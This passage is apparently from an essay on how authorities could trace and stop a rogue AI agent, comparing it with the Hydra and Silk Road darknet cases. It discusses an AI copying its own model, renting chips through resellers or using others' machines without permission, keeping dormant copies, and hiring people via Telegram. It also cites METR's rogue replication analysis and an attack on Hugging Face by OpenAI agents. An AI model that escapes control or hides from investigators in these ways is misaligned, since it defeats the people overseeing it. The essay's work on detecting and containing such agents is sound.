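A rogue AI agent needs a computer, but not necessarily one it pays for. Many agents are small programs that send each question to a model running in a company's data centre. A rogue agent of this type could run on an old laptop, and seizing the laptop would achieve little if the program was also saved elsewhere. But the company that runs the model could close the agent's account, and without the model the agent could not work out what to do. The company is an even better hub to target than Hydra's servers were, because it is known, has an address and can inspect its own machines without a search warrant.

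An AI that had taken a copy of its own model would not depend on that company, but it would need much more hardware. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Chips in recent years have commonly had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the AI would need at least 13 of them just to load the model. Data centres usually rent them out in groups of eight, which brings the number to 16. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, these would cost about $23,000 a month, roughly twice the amount on Pavlov's invoices for Hydra. Smaller models are far cheaper to run, though less capable.

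An AI could also use other people's computers without permission. It would then have no invoice to pay, so it wouldn't leave the kind of record that was most useful in the Pavlov case. But the owner of the machines has a reason to notice and can switch them off without a court order. Sixteen busy chips are expensive and draw a lot of power, so an owner who couldn't use them for their own work would probably notice before long.

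#### Finding the right customer

People disagree about how easy it would be to stop an AI from buying computing power. Some argue that it should be simple, because powerful chips are scarce, a fairly small number of companies rent them out in bulk, and a government could tell those companies to refuse anyone they can't identify. Others argue that an AI wouldn't apply in its own name. It could deal with a small reseller, or have a person or a company rent the machines for it, and the large provider would see another paying customer.

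Hydra's case supports the second view, at least about the purchase. Hydra was the world's largest darknet market, and for years it rented dozens of servers in Germany through a company. The provider had little reason to be suspicious, because a drug market's servers look much like any others from the outside. But the arrangement also produced the invoices and the email account that prosecutors later used. A rule requiring customers to identify themselves may therefore give investigators a lead even if it doesn't block the sale.

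In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, to verify who their foreign customers were and report those training very powerful AI models. The proposal had not become a binding rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on. Large providers have their own reasons to know who is paying them, such as preventing fraud. But they check a credit card to make sure they will be paid, which doesn't establish that a person is behind the account.

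METR took the pessimistic side in a November 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which agents outside human control earn money, acquire computing power and copy themselves. It found no decisive barrier to such agents becoming very numerous, and thought authorities would struggle to shut them down if they were spread across many hidden groups of computers. The agents it described did not yet exist, and much of the analysis rested on comparisons with human cybercriminals. In early 2026, METR still judged that agents inside the leading companies could not make a rogue deployment highly robust.

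Hydra's shutdown suggests that police could often find the servers of cybercriminal gangs that survive for years. These gangs often survive because their servers or members are in a country whose government won't help. An AI hosted in such a country would have the same protection, but it would lose it if the government came to see the AI as a threat to its own interests. That is more likely with an AI nobody controls than with a gang that attacks only foreigners.

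#### The race against copying

The third claim is the weakest. Moving a 1,000-gigabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two and a quarter hours. The Hydra investigation took at least eight months, so an AI that could copy its model freely would have had time to do so more than 2,000 times.

That number overstates the problem, because a copied file is not a running AI. Each running copy in the example above costs $23,000 a month and needs a host, an account and a way to pay. Copies that share a wallet are not independent, as explained earlier, and copies with separate wallets must each earn enough to cover their own costs. Running a hundred copies would cost $2.3 million a month, more than almost any agent is known to have earned honestly.

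However, a dormant copy of the agent costs almost nothing to store, and a surviving copy, a human sympathiser or a curious stranger who finds the file could start it later. Police who have seized every running machine therefore can't be sure that they have stopped the agent for good, whereas the German police could be fairly confident that they had shut down Hydra.

Hydra never came back, although its operators could have kept a spare copy of the website's software and, in April 2022, some security experts expected it to return. But Hydra had lost things that mattered more than its software. A restored site would have had no Bitcoin to pay the shops, its server administrator was in custody, and customers would have had good reason to suspect that the police were running it. A restored AI might have similar problems with its workers.

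The claim is much stronger for an AI that still runs only on its developer's machines. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were running on machines that OpenAI knew about and could turn off, and the model's file was not known to have left them. The best chance to apply the lesson of Hydra's servers is therefore before an AI has a copy of itself elsewhere, and the developer is better placed to do this than the police.

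### What a job advertisement leaves behind

A hidden employer that wants to hire strangers has to let them find it. It needs an account to post the advertisement, a place to publish it and an address for replies, and each of these can be traced.

The American market Silk Road is the best-known example of how this can go wrong. In January 2011 a user called "altoid" was among the first people to mention the site in public. That October someone with the same username advertised on a Bitcoin forum for an IT expert. The advertisement didn't mention drugs, but it asked applicants to write to an email address that contained the name Ross Ulbricht. An American tax investigator connected the posts in 2013, and the FBI cited them in its complaint against Ulbricht, the site's founder.

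Ulbricht posted the advertisement months after Silk Road opened, when he already had something to hide. The post became evidence only because the forum had kept it for two years. A capable AI might never reuse a name so carelessly, but it could leave the same kind of record if it began hiring before it had any reason to hide, perhaps while still doing its assigned work. Its early accounts would probably also belong to its user or developer.

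Hiring sites built for AI agents keep records beyond the advertisement itself. Researchers could see from RentAHuman's records which account had posted each listing and through which technical route. The site's operators can presumably see much more, including payments and messages. Police who obtained those records would learn about every job the account had posted, not just the one they were investigating.

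Telegram matters most, because Hydra's successors and their shops recruit through it, as did the Russians who hired the London arsonists. For years it had a reputation for ignoring the police. Under its privacy policy, it might hand over a user's phone number and internet address if a court confirmed that the user was a terrorism suspect. In September 2024, a month after French police detained its founder, Pavel Durov, Telegram extended this to suspects in other crimes that break its rules. The change had a large effect, at least in the United States, where by its own figures Telegram met 14 requests in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 in the year as a whole.

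A phone number and an internet address reveal less than a name, but each leads to another company with records. The number might belong to someone who opened the account for a small fee, as some RentAHuman advertisers had asked people to do. That person would be one more intermediary for the police to question. The internet address could be more damaging to an AI than to a human recruiter. A recruiter's address may lead to a café or a shared connection, which he can leave. If an AI sent its messages directly from the machine it was running on, the address would lead to its host.

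The change has limits, because Telegram can only hand over the data it holds, which may be out of date, and it answers some governments more readily than others. Recruiters have also moved before when a service became risky for them. Daly and Shortis describe Russian channels that promoted drugs, closed under pressure from the authorities and reopened under new names. Each move loses some of the audience, though, and honest applicants also have more trouble finding an employer who keeps moving.

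### When the new recruit is a police officer

Investigators can apply for the job themselves instead of waiting for a worker to come forward. An officer hired as a courier would learn the account that orders come from, the location of at least one master stash and the address that wages are paid from. The officer could learn all this without knowing who the employer is, so compartmentalisation only partly protects against infiltration.

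Silk Road shows how far an infiltrator can get. In the summer of 2013 Jared Der-Yeghiayan, an American Homeland Security agent, took over a Silk Road staff member's account and kept working for Ulbricht under that name. The two had never met, and the job didn't require it. On 1 October Der-Yeghiayan started an online chat with Ulbricht while FBI agents watched Ulbricht typing in a public library in San Francisco. Der-Yeghiayan asked him to look at a message on the site, which meant logging in as its administrator. The agents seized the laptop while it was still open. It contained a journal and records of Ulbricht's conversations with staff.

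The more people an employer hires, the more likely it is to hire an undercover officer. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an officer and the employer can't tell. A shop that hires 40 couriers has about a 4 per cent chance of hiring at least one officer. An AI that needed 4,000 hires to get 1,000 tasks done, as in the earlier example, would have a 98 per cent chance. If only one applicant in 10,000 were an officer, the AI's chance would still be about 33 per cent.

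One undercover officer among thousands of workers might learn very little, and an AI could drop any worker who asked odd questions. But the FBI caught Ulbricht in a library by matching an online conversation to the person having it, and a similar method may work on a machine. If investigators already suspected a particular server, an officer working for the AI could send it a question at an agreed time, and the company that owned the building could tell them whether the server became active at that moment.
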